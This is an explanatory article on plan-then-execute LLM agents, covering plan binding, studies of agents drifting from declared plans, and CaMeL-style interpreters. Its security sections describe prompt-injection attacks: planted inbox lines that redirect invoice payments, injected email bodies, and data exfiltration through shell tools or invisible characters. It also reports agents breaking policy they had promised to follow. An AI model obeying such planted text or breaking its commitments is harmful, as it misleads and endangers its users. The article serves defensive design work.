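# Plan-then-execute agents that are held to their declared plans

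## Plans, tool calls and what it means to bind one to the other

A plan-then-execute agent is a language model that writes a plan for a task, then works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until the task is done. In common designs, nothing forces the model to follow its plan. Some systems enforce the plan with ordinary software that sits between the model and the outside world and runs only the actions that fit what the model declared. Engineers built many of these systems to defend against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Enforcement also helps ensure that an agent does what it said it would do, but it can reduce flexibility, cause tasks to fail, and take up time and human attention.

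### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To send an email or move money, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, and software called the harness carries it out. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that the harness runs in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a call to `shell` with the command `cat README.md`. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, which may be after hundreds of calls.

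So the model never touches the mailbox or the bank account directly. It affects the world only through the harness, where software can compare a call with the plan before the call runs. "The agent" therefore means both the model and the harness, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the two together. An agent can keep to its plan because the model follows it or because the harness prevents the model from departing from it.

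One small task serves as the example throughout. A user asks an agent to pay the March invoice from Brook Plumbing and to tell Dana. The 380-euro invoice is in the user's inbox.

Most agents would do this with a ReAct loop, named after the paper *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model writes a short thought, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. In the paper's notation, the agent at step t has the context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), which is every observation and action so far, and it picks its next action from that context. A thought adds to the context but changes nothing outside it. Thoughts may contain plans, which the model can rewrite at any step, so the loop is adaptable. If the search for "Brook Plumbing" finds nothing, the model tries "Brook". On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, ReAct with one or two examples in the prompt beat earlier trained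 systems by 34 percentage points.

The alternative is to split the work between a planner and an executor. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe the planner as a strong model that turns the request into a structured plan, which can be a numbered list, a JSON object or a graph of steps and their dependencies. The executor then carries out the plan, and can be a smaller model, a ReAct agent confined to a single step, or a simple code loop with no model. Some designs add a human or automatic verifier that inspects the plan before anything runs.

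Planning before acting was first used to get better or cheaper answers, not to enforce the plan. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) prompted a model to devise a plan and then carry it out, because models were leaving out steps in word problems. The same month, *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) had a planner write every tool call before any tool had returned a result, with placeholders for the results to come. The aim was to reduce cost, since a ReAct loop sends its whole history back to the model at every step. Planning all the calls at once cut token use by 64% on average across six benchmarks, with slightly better accuracy.

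### Why anyone would bind a plan

One reason is that agents drift from their own plans. Drift is any action, attempted or executed, that the agent's declaration does not cover. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a study of programming agents, calls the plan in these agents' instructions "only advisory and without enforcement". The model reasons at each step from whatever is in its context, so a plan from near the beginning may influence it less as error messages and file contents accumulate. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) found that on three of four benchmarks, fewer than half of the runs kept the declared steps in order. Not all drift is bad, though. If the agent discovers that somebody paid Brook Plumbing last week, it should abandon its plan, and a system that forbids this has a drawback.

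The other reason is prompt injection, where instructions planted in material the agent reads are meant to make it act against its user's wishes. Suppose a message in the inbox contains a line telling the reader to forward every invoice to an outside address. In a ReAct loop, that line becomes part of c_t, from which the model picks its next action. Nothing in the design marks the line as text to read but not obey. If the list of tool calls is fixed before the agent opens the inbox, the planted line cannot add a call.

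Injected text can still do damage within the planned calls. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to write an email to the boss's address with the body left blank. Text planted in the calendar cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the body in any way the attacker likes. The plan protects the control flow (which actions run, and in what order) but not the data flow (which values pass between them).

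These two reasons call for much the same software, so it is easy to mistake success at one for success at the other. An agent that reads the poisoned message before writing its plan may declare that it will forward the invoices and then do so, following its plan exactly while the attacker succeeds. A fixed plan that blocks the forwarding protects the user, however, without showing whether the model would have kept to the plan if nothing had forced it to.

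### What a plan permits

For the invoice, the agent might declare this:

```
1. invoice         = search_inbox(from "Brook Plumbing", month "March")
2. amount, account = extract(invoice)
3. transfer(amount, account)      only if amount is at most 400 euros
4. send_email(to Dana, text ____)
```

The cap in step 3 is there because the planner writes the plan before anyone has opened the invoice.

A run is the sequence of tool calls that actually execute, with their arguments. A plan P fixes a set A(P) of permitted runs. A run conforms to the plan if it is in A(P), and binding the plan means that only conforming runs can execute. For example, a run that searches, extracts, transfers 380 euros to the account on the invoice and emails Dana is in A(P), but the same run with a transfer of 3,800 euros is not.

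Software has to apply this one call at a time, without knowing how the run will end. It allows a call if the sequence so far, with that call added, could still be the beginning of a permitted run. Unfinished runs must therefore count as permitted too, or the software would have to refuse the first call. As a result, blocking can stop the agent from doing anything it did not declare, but it cannot ensure that the agent does everything it declared. If the model pays the plumber and then stops, the run conforms even though Dana hears nothing. Only a design in which software triggers the steps itself can ensure that all the declared steps are carried out.

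Two papers come close to this definition. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a plan as a single finite sequence of concrete actions, which corresponds to a plan so exact that A(P) holds one complete run. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) treats a plan as a sequence or graph of steps, each with an action, inputs and outputs. It attaches the idea of a permitted set to policies, which concern what an agent is allowed to do, while a plan concerns how the agent may complete the task. One of its sample policies allows a money transfer only to a verified contact. If Brook Plumbing is not in the user's contacts, the agent can follow its plan exactly and still break that policy. If the agent spends 50 euros on something for a contact, it satisfies the policy but departs from the plan.

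The value of conformity depends on the size of A(P). An agent with ten tools has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible sequences of four tool calls, ignoring arguments. The plan "deal with the plumbing invoice" excludes none of them. A plan that names four different tools, each to be used once in any order, permits 24, and a plan that also fixes the order permits one. Even then, the arguments can vary. If step 3 capped the amount without tying it to the invoice, it would permit 40,000 different amounts, counting in cents, and the blank in step 4 permits a separate run for every text that could be sent to Dana. Naming a very general tool hardly narrows a plan. Codex's `shell` function takes any command, so a plan to "run shell commands" permits nearly everything the computer can do.

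An agent can thus score perfectly on conformity by declaring very little, so a conformity rate means little without some idea of how restrictive the plans were. The rate also depends on the checker. When Oota and colleagues tested whether runs kept their declared structure, their verifier required the steps to appear in order but allowed extra actions in between. That is reasonable for measuring whether a run kept the plan's outline, but it would be useless for blocking unplanned actions, since an agent could search, extract, transfer, buy a gift card and email Dana, and still pass.

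The way a plan is written also matters. Xiang and colleagues show one task both as a plain checklist and as typed steps with named inputs and outputs, much like the invoice plan above. With a checklist, someone has to decide which call counts as which step before A(P) is clearly defined. Oota and colleagues had to remove non-actionable text from the plans and then match steps to actions with separate rules for each benchmark.

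### Five levels of agreement

In a single run, an agent may do what it said in one sense but not in another. Below, we distinguish five levels of say-do consistency, the agreement between what an agent declares and what it does.

| Level | What has to agree | How the invoice run can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent uses only the functions it declared | It also deletes the email with the invoice |
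| Order | The steps run in the declared sequence | It tells Dana the bill is paid, then pays it |
| Arguments | The values it passes are ones the plan allows | It transfers 3,800 euros |
| Effects | The world changes as the plan implied | The bank rejects a correct transfer, and Dana reads that the money has gone |
| Purpose | The actions serve the declared aim | The invoice is a forgery with a fraudster's account number, and the agent pays it |

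Tools, order and arguments are all visible in the calls, so software can check them before the calls run. Much of the measurement so far covers only the top of the table. Liu and colleagues score a programming agent on whether it went through every phase of its plan, whether it did so in order, and whether it added phases of its own. In one of their examples, the agent tried to reproduce a bug before looking around the code, although the plan had these the other way round. All four planned phases occurred, so coverage was perfect, but only three were in the right relative order, which gives an order score of 0.75. These scores don't depend on which file the agent edited, so an agent could get full marks even if it patched the wrong one.

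A call's effects exist only after it runs, and the agent's own account of them is poor evidence. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may finish with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation is in the database. In Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent, one check covers the calls and caps the refund amount argument at 100 dollars, while another looks up whether the refund went through.

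Purpose is the hardest part of a plan to bind, because the call does not include it. The transfer to the forger's account uses the declared tool at the declared step, the amount is under the cap, and the account number comes from the source the plan specified. A person or another model has to judge whether the transfer still counts as "paying Brook Plumbing".

An agent can fail at one level and still succeed at the others. If it pays the right bill through the plumber's website, it has failed on tools but succeeded on effects and purpose. Most users would be content with that, but a security engineer would not, because a barrier that acts before the calls run can check only the calls.

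### Three designs

An agent can see its advisory plan, but nothing makes the agent follow it, so a transfer of 3,800 euros would go through whether or not it was in the plan. Codex has had a tool of this kind, `update_plan`, in which the model records steps and marks them as pending, in progress or completed. In *plan_tool.rs*, from a third-party fork of Codex called AGCodex, a programmer commented that the function "doesn't do anything useful" beyond giving the model a structured way to record a plan that other software can display. The function returns "Plan updated" and the agent's loop continues. According to *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026), a change merged on 31 August 2026 switched the tool off by default.

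A plan can also be a program. The model writes the four invoice steps as code, and an interpreter runs them, as in CaMeL, a system whose plan stays fixed from start to finish. Because no model chooses the next call, planted text cannot influence that choice, and the tools and their order match the plan automatically. Oota and colleagues did not score order for the runs in which their software imposed the structure, because the executor's records already established it. The drawback is that the program handles only the cases the model anticipated when writing it. If Brook Plumbing sent the bill in two parts, the program may pay half of it or stop.

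The remaining design leaves the model in its loop and puts a gate in front of the tools. A gate is software that checks each call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. In the architecture that Xiang and colleagues propose, the executor receives negative feedback when an action is blocked, which can lead to replanning, a change of plan after execution has begun. With a gate, the agent can retry the search under another name if the declaration allows it, and the transfer of 3,800 euros is blocked. A gate also records the calls the model attempted but did not get to make, which a program cannot do. These calls are direct evidence of how far the model would have strayed without the gate.

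## What agents do when the plan is only advice

In 2026 several groups measured how closely agents keep to a plan, rule or promise when no software enforces it. The experiments had no attacker, so every departure came from the agent itself. The results are evidence about whether agents do what they say they will, and they bear on security only indirectly. A monitor that treats any departure from the plan as a sign of hijacking will raise many false alarms, because agents also depart from their plans when no one is attacking them.

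### How often agents keep to their own plans

Oota and colleagues ran the most direct test, using agents built on three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B). They tested them on 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, 1,341 website tasks from Mind2Web, 204 website tasks from WebArena, and 500 reported bugs from SWE-bench Verified, which the agent has to fix by changing the code of real software projects. None of the three is a frontier model, and stronger models may drift more or less.

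The study compared three conditions. In the first, a ReAct loop worked without a plan. In the second, the model wrote a plan and the same loop received it in its prompt, so the plan was only advisory. In the third, the model only chose how to organise the work, and ordinary software passed the task to an executor with that kind of organisation built into its control flow.

The model chose from four planning modes. A predefined plan does not change during the run. A sequential plan lets the agent revise the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and assigns each to a worker. In search mode, the agent writes several plans, tries each from a fresh start and keeps the run that a judging model rates best.

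The researchers scored the advisory runs with their rule-based verifier, which allows extra actions between the declared steps. In one example, the plan was to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent went to one countertop, then to a second, took the mug there and did the rest as planned. This run passes despite the extra stop. A run fails if even one declared step has no matching action or comes out of order. The score does not depend on whether the actions achieved anything.

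The table shows the percentage of advisory runs that kept the declared structure. Each cell gives the range across the three models.

| Benchmark | All runs | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 53–92 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6 | 62–73 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 | 4–11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4 | 33–48 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 | 0–4 |
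| WebArena | 42.2–67.9 | 66–85 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 | 5–33 |

The study's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks. That range leaves out the worst result, on SWE-bench, where Gemma kept only 12.1% of its plans.

Longer plans fared worse on every benchmark, partly because a run passes only if every step passes, and a longer plan has more steps that can fail. An agent that keeps each step with probability 0.8, independently of the others, would keep about 37% of its plans with four or five steps and about 24% of those with six or seven. DeepSeek's figures on ALFWorld were 36.7% and 21.4%, so a constant failure rate per step would explain them without assuming that the model follows its plan less closely as the run goes on.

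Steady slippage at each step doesn't fully explain Gemma's results. Gemma kept 49.6% of its four- and five-step plans on ALFWorld, and a steady rate would have left about 36% of the next-longer group intact, but only 4.8% were. Hierarchical plans averaged nine or ten steps on ALFWorld, and Qwen kept 4.6% of them and Gemma 0.8%.

Some of the recorded failures may be sensible revisions, because a sequential plan is by definition open to change but the verifier still compares the run with the steps as declared. DeepSeek chose the sequential mode for at least 107 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks. Revision is probably not the main cause of failure, though. If it were, agents should have kept their predefined plans more often than their sequential ones, but on Mind2Web DeepSeek kept 56.6% of its sequential plans and 29.0% of its predefined ones, which were only slightly longer. On SWE-bench, predefined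 plans did slightly better, at 29.6% against 23.0%. Declaring a plan final did not reliably make an agent follow it.

The scoring is unreliable. Two people independently judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71 of them, a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The verifier's kappa with the two people was 0.31 and 0.34, so it did about as well as a second person would have, but only because people disagree so much about whether a run followed a plan written in ordinary prose. Matching errors also increase with plan length, since one overlooked step fails the whole run. The figures are good evidence that agents often leave their plans, but poor evidence for any exact rate or for a difference of a few points between models.

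### What happens when the executor imposes the structure

Oota and colleagues also ran each of the four executors on every task, regardless of which mode the model would have chosen. These are DeepSeek's success rates, in per cent.

| Design | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0 | 38.4 | 45.5 |
| Advisory plan | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.2 |
| Predefined plan, enforced | 55.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
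| Sequential executor | 63.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 |
| Hierarchical executor | 84.0 | 44.2 | 53.7 |
| Search executor | 91.8 | 40.0 | 58.0 |

An advisory plan helped very little. Compared with having no plan, it raised task success in six of the twelve model-benchmark pairs and lowered it in the other six.

Comparing the advisory plan with the enforced predefined plan comes closest to isolating the effect of binding, because the predefined executor adds no replanning, workers or second attempt. It did better than the advisory plan in nine of the twelve pairs, tied in one and did worse in two, both on WebArena. Several of the nine gains were only about a point. The largest was Gemma's on ALFWorld, from 15.3% to 51.5%. Rigidity seems to explain part of DeepSeek's ten-point loss on WebArena, since a planner cannot know what a web page contains before the agent opens it. It cannot explain all of the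 loss, because the sequential executor can revise its plan and still scored only 38.9% there.

Search produced the highest figures, but with a larger budget. It tried an average of 3.35 candidate plans per task, with a maximum of four, and the benchmark reset the environment before each one. Most real tasks can't be reset, so an agent that handled the plumber's invoice this way could pay it three times before choosing which run to keep.

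To find out how much the extra attempts contributed to search's results, the researchers ran plain ReAct three times on each task and had the same judge pick one run. This brought DeepSeek to 52.6% on ALFWorld, far below search. It reached 45.2% on WebArena, against 58.0% for search, and 41.0% on SWE-bench, against 40.0%. At least one of the three ReAct runs succeeded on 59.4% of WebArena tasks, slightly more than search solved, but the judge often failed to pick a successful run.

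The hierarchical executor got DeepSeek to 84.0% on ALFWorld without fresh starts, although it generally needed more model calls and tokens than the simpler designs. Finishing the plan was only loosely related to finishing the task. Hierarchical runs completed every declared step in 37.1% of ALFWorld tasks, so the agent succeeded with part of its plan undone in at least 46.9% of them. The predefined executor completed the whole plan more often, in 58.7% of tasks, but solved fewer of them. On SWE-bench, it reached the end of its plan in 1% of tasks and still fixed 37% of the bugs. Software that triggers the steps in order guarantees their order, but the agent may still hit the step limit (24 environment steps per task) before it reaches the last one.

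How good a plan looked was also a poor guide to whether its task would succeed. A judging model scored DeepSeek's ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing the runs. The advisory plans averaged 2.84, as high as any group, and the search plans averaged 2.53, although search succeeded almost twice as often. Within each mode, the correlation between a plan's score and its task's success never exceeded 0.181. If people judge plans roughly as this model did, having a person approve the plan before execution may do little to screen out plans that will fail.

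Models also chose badly among the planning modes. DeepSeek solved 72.1% of ALFWorld tasks when it picked its own mode, against 91.8% when it used search every time. The researchers also shuffled the choices among the tasks, so that each mode was used just as often but no longer matched to particular tasks. The real choices did not beat the shuffled ones by more than chance would explain in any of the ten pairs they tested, and ranged from 2.5 points worse to 0.9 points better.

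Extra reasoning before choosing a mode lowered DeepSeek's ALFWorld result to 65.6%, and adding eight worked examples then raised it to 81.2%. Picking the best mode for each task in hindsight would have solved 95.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, fewer than the 97.8% solved by three tries with search alone. The declared mode seems to reflect the model's habits more than the task, so an executor that enforces the declaration enforces those habits as well.

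### When the developers write the plan

Many coding agents get their plan from the people who wrote the prompt, so keeping to it means following instructions rather than carrying out a plan the agent declared itself. Liu and colleagues studied this kind of plan-following in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent whose standard prompt lays out four phases: navigate the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. They used four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small), mainly on 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified.

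Their compliance score combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

As in the earlier bug-fixing example, coverage is the share of planned phases that occur in the run, and order is the share that first occur in the right relative order. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that appear in the plan or the run.

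If an agent navigates, patches the code and submits, it completes two of the four phases, so coverage is 0.5. Those two phases are in the right sequence, so order is 2/4, also 0.5. The agent does nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. The score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. Skipping a phase lowers both coverage and order. An agent that completed all four phases in order but also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan did not mention, would lose points only on fidelity (4/5) and score 0.93.

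This measure is coarse but reliable. Two annotators labelled 320 actions by phase, and they and the software agreed with a kappa of 0.99. Telling a patch from a test is much easier than deciding whether an agent has carried out a step such as "identify the location of a pillow", from one of the ALFWorld plans.

The researchers tried eight settings.

| Setting | Plan in the prompt | Effect on bugs fixed |
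|---|---|---|
| Standard | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate | DeepSeek-V3 fixes 191 of 497 |
| No plan | None | All four models fix fewer |
| No reproduction | Navigate, patch, validate | All four fix fewer, DeepSeek-R1 most of all |
| No validation | Navigate, reproduce, patch | GPT-5 mini falls sharply, DeepSeek-V3 slightly |
| Existing tests added | Standard, with the project's own tests at the start and end | DeepSeek-V3 falls, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small barely move |
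| Summary added | Standard, with a summary of changes at the end | Little change, except that DeepSeek-R1 collapses |
| Reordered | Navigate, patch, reproduce, validate | DeepSeek-V3 fixes 196, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small somewhat fewer than before |
| Reminders | Standard, repeated every five steps | All four models fix more |

The reordered plan is the best test of whether an agent follows its instructions or its habits. Devstral-small's order score was close to 1 whenever the plan had its usual sequence. When patching was moved ahead of reproduction, the score averaged 0.75 in its successful runs. An agent that ignored the change every time would also score 0.75, because three of the four phases would still be in the right relative order. Without any plan, Devstral-small mostly went through the standard phases. Its high compliance with the standard plan is therefore weak evidence that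 it was following the plan.

Advice still has some influence. When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than with no plan, as if the omission mildly discouraged it. The two DeepSeek models skipped more of the standard plan than the others did, but were hurt more when it was removed.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan does more harm than no plan. The GPT-5 mini results support this well. That model relies on validation to catch and repair its own faulty patches, and its success fell sharply when the plan left that phase out. The DeepSeek-R1 results are weaker support. In the setting without reproduction, the model wrote malformed tool calls on 349 bugs, and the harness ended the runs after repeated errors. Adding a request for a closing summary, which could hardly make the plan worse, led to the same failure on 413 bugs.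 These failures look more like a reaction to any change in the prompt than an effect of a bad plan.

The standard plan can cause failures. Without a plan, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fixed 23, 11, 28 and 34 bugs respectively that they had missed with it. Much of this was luck, since the same agent can pass a task on one try and fail it on another. Excluding bugs whose outcome varied between repeated runs leaves 4, 7, 16 and 4. In those cases, the agent with the plan followed it, wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept changing the code to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote the correct patch.

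Reminders worked better than any change to the plan's content. They raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance to 0.85 in successful runs and 0.83 in failed ones. With the added summary, its scores were 0.81 and 0.78, nearly the same as under the standard plan. The other three models' compliance stayed about the same with reminders, but all four models fixed more bugs, so the benefit did not come only from following the plan more closely.

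In the standard runs, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded more often when they followed the plan more closely. GPT-5 mini showed a nonsignificant trend in the opposite direction because it skipped reproducing easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. On 31 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, average compliance fell by 13%.

### The decision an agent has just stated

Agents look far more reliable over a single step. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker in a simulator. In one setting, each model reasoned in prose, wrote a line naming its decision (fold, check, call or raise), and then gave the action that the simulator carried out.

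Without the tagged line, a researcher has to extract the decision from the prose. Wang first tried this with a parser that took the last phrase such as "should raise". By that measure, the action contradicted the stated decision in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With the tagged line, the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. Most of the apparent mismatch came from the parser, because players who think aloud mention several options before they settle on one. The parser also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses. A third model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, contradicted its tag in 1.4% of cases, but it wrote the tag in only 62% of its responses.

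The remaining gap comes earlier, between the reasoning and the decision. To see it, Wang had the models write down their estimated equity (the player's chance of winning the hand), their estimated pot odds (the price of staying in as a share of the pot after the call), a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167 and copied out the rule correctly. The rule required a raise, but Haiku decided to call, and it then called.

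This kind of mistake occurred in 11.3% of Haiku's 1,928 fully readable decisions. Of the errors that Wang could classify, a third were of this kind, 37.8% came from poor estimates of equity, and 28.8% came from borderline hands. Nearly all the misapplied rules (99.5%) were too cautious, which suggests that the model could do the comparison but that phrases such as "marginal strength" overrode the result. In a separate run, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut the mistake from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of its decisions, so the frequency of the mistake depends heavily on the model.

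The parser's failure is also a reason for caution about the plan-keeping rates on ALFWorld and the other benchmarks, because software had to work out from prose what the agent had committed to there too. Some of the drift that Oota and colleagues report may be of the same kind as the 26.4%. Plans written as explicit, machine-readable steps would show how much, but the study did not use them.

### Standing rules and general promises

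Developers also give coding agents permanent rules, in files such as AGENTS.md that the agent loads at the start of every session. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared such rules with changes that agents had made in real projects. They generated a small script for each rule that left a trace in the files, such as a naming convention, to check the relevant changes. They excluded rules that leave no trace, such as "run the linter".

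Average compliance over 2,053 rules was 59.8%, but hardly any individual rule came near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules every time and 37.3% never. Part of this split comes from small samples, since half the rules had three relevant changes or fewer. But even among rules with at least five relevant changes, 86.2% were always or never followed. One possible reason is that a rule often either matches what the agent would have done anyway or conflicts with it, as the reordered plan did for Devstral-small.

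In a sample of 94 of the scripts, only 71.3% did what the rule required. Some were too strict because they treated an example in the file as a requirement, and many passed a change whenever they found nothing to check.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested a broader kind of commitment. They asked three models what they would do if pressed to break company policy, and all three promised to follow it in every run. They then gave each model a workplace scenario with several options and challenged its choice. After the challenge, GLM-5.3-Flash chose an option that broke the policy in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and Gemma 4 in 2.9%. Because the promise never varied, the gap between what each model said and what it did is just the rate at which it broke the policy.

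### Why the rates differ

Each study held agents to a different kind of statement, and scored them differently.

| Study | Statement | Who made it, and when | What counts as a match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oota and colleagues | Plan for the task | The agent, before it acts | Every step, in order | 12–68% of runs |
| Liu and colleagues | Four-phase workflow | Developers, in the prompt | Partial credit for phases, order and absence of extras | 0.42–0.92 on a scale of 0 to 1, with reminders |
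| Wang | Next action | The agent, just before it acts | The same action | 98.2–99.3% of decisions |
| Voria and colleagues | Project rule | Developers, in a standing file | The changed files satisfy a script | 59.8% on average per rule |
| Kang and colleagues | Promise to obey policy | The agent, before it sees the case | A permitted choice after a challenge | 93.8–97.1% of runs |

The studies also examine different ones of the five levels of consistency. A plan's structure concerns the order of steps, a poker decision is close to a choice of tool, and a script that inspects changed files checks effects.

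The unit of scoring matters as much. A plan fails if the agent misses one step, whereas a poker player is scored on each decision separately. If agents drifted only because they sometimes failed to do what they had just decided, at the 0.7–1.8% rate that Wang measured, they would get through six steps without a slip about 90–96% of the time. On ALFWorld, agents kept to between 5% and 21% of their plans with six or seven steps. The models and tasks differ, and the verifier is noisy, but those problems are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

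A better explanation is that the model makes a new decision at every step, influenced by what it has just read, and carries it out faithfully. The departure happens when the new decision replaces the old plan. None of these studies measured both kinds of agreement in the same runs, so this is an inference. If it is right, a gate that compares each call with a purpose stated alongside it will find almost perfect agreement and catch little drift. Comparing each call with a plan from the start of the task will catch far more, including many changes the agent was right to make.

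## Plans written as programs and run by an interpreter

If agents leave their plans because the model makes a new decision at every step, one remedy is to remove those decisions. The strictest way to do this is to have the model write the whole plan before it reads any outside data, then have ordinary software carry it out, so the tools and their order cannot change. Mistakes can still enter through the values passed between steps, and the plan itself may be wrong from the start. Engineers have added checks for both problems, but the checks have large drawbacks.

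### What a fixed list of calls leaves open

The simplest version is the plan-then-execute pattern of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. As the calendar example showed, it fixes the list of tool calls but not their arguments. This matters a great deal when the tools are general, because an attacker can misuse them without making the agent depart from its plan. For example, if an assistant that tidies files has committed to using only `find` and `mv`, text planted in a file can still lead it to search for sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. Similarly, if an agent has planned to search the mailbox and answer an attacker's email, hidden instructions in the email could make it look up something confidential and encode it in the reply in invisible characters.

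The pattern also assumes that the user's request contains no malicious instructions. If a user pastes in text from a malicious web page without noticing the instructions in it, the planner reads them before it writes the plan. The more elaborate designs built on this pattern rely on the same assumption.

How much usefulness an agent loses by following a fixed plan depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for an email and calendar assistant, since the content of a message should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. A database agent loses more, because it can no longer check whether a query's result answers the question. Even the email assistant needs more than a list of actions to tell the user's regular collaborators about a holiday. Nobody knows in advance how many messages it has to send, so the plan needs a loop, and a plan with loops and conditions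 is a program.

### Two models and an interpreter

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning, 2025) has the model write its plan as a program, which an interpreter runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends it.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models, as the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees tool output. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. The program calls the quarantined model like a function, giving it text and a question, and the model has to answer in a format that the program declares, such as a number or an email address.

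An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It makes the tool calls, calls the quarantined model where the program requires it, and stores each result in a variable. The privileged model refers to the variables by name and never receives their contents. A planted instruction that reaches the quarantined model can at most change the value of a variable.

That value may still become the destination of a payment, so the interpreter attaches two records to every value. One lists its sources, and the other lists its readers, meaning who may see it. For a calendar event, the readers depend on the user and the people invited. The event's description counts as trusted only if the user wrote it.

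Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. The policy is a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their records, and returns either permission or a refusal with a reason.

### The plumber's account number

For an interpreter of this kind, the invoice task might look like this:

```
dana    = find_contact("Dana")
emails  = search_inbox(sender="Brook Plumbing", month="March")
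invoice = ask_quarantined("Find the amount and account number", emails, Invoice)
if invoice.amount <= 400:
    transfer(amount=invoice.amount, account=invoice.account)
    send_email(to=dana.address, body="The March invoice from Brook Plumbing is paid.")
```

The tool names are hypothetical, and `Invoice` is a format that holds one amount and one account number. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward every invoice, the program has no line that does so, and the quarantined model could put the instruction only in the amount or the account number.

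A forger does not need an instruction. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that an attacker's account number in an invoice can misdirect a payment even when the plan is correct. That would happen at the `transfer` line above if nothing checked where the account number came from. The records make that check possible:

| Value | Where it comes from | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| "Brook Plumbing", 400, the message to Dana | The user's request and the planner's program | Yes |
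| `dana.address` | The user's address book | Yes, if only the user can edit it |
| `emails` | The inbox, which anyone can write to | No |
| `invoice.amount`, `invoice.account` | The quarantined model, reading the emails | No |

One CaMeL policy that Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce guards password changes. It permits the call if the new password is trusted, and otherwise refuses because the password does not come from the user. A provenance rule of the same form for payments would be:

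```
if is_trusted(args["account"]):
    return Allowed()
return Denied("The account number does not come from a trusted source.")
```

Under this rule, the interpreter looks up Dana, searches the inbox, extracts the invoice and stops at the transfer. It stops whether the invoice is genuine or forged, because the rule can only check where the number came from, not whether it is correct.

The planner could avoid the refusal by writing a program that takes the account number from the bank's list of saved payees, which may include Brook Plumbing if the user has paid it before. A forged invoice could then change only the amount, up to the cap, and the money would still go to the real plumber. A stricter sample rule in CaMeLoT forbids a transfer if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. Under that rule, the user would also have to specify the 380 euros.

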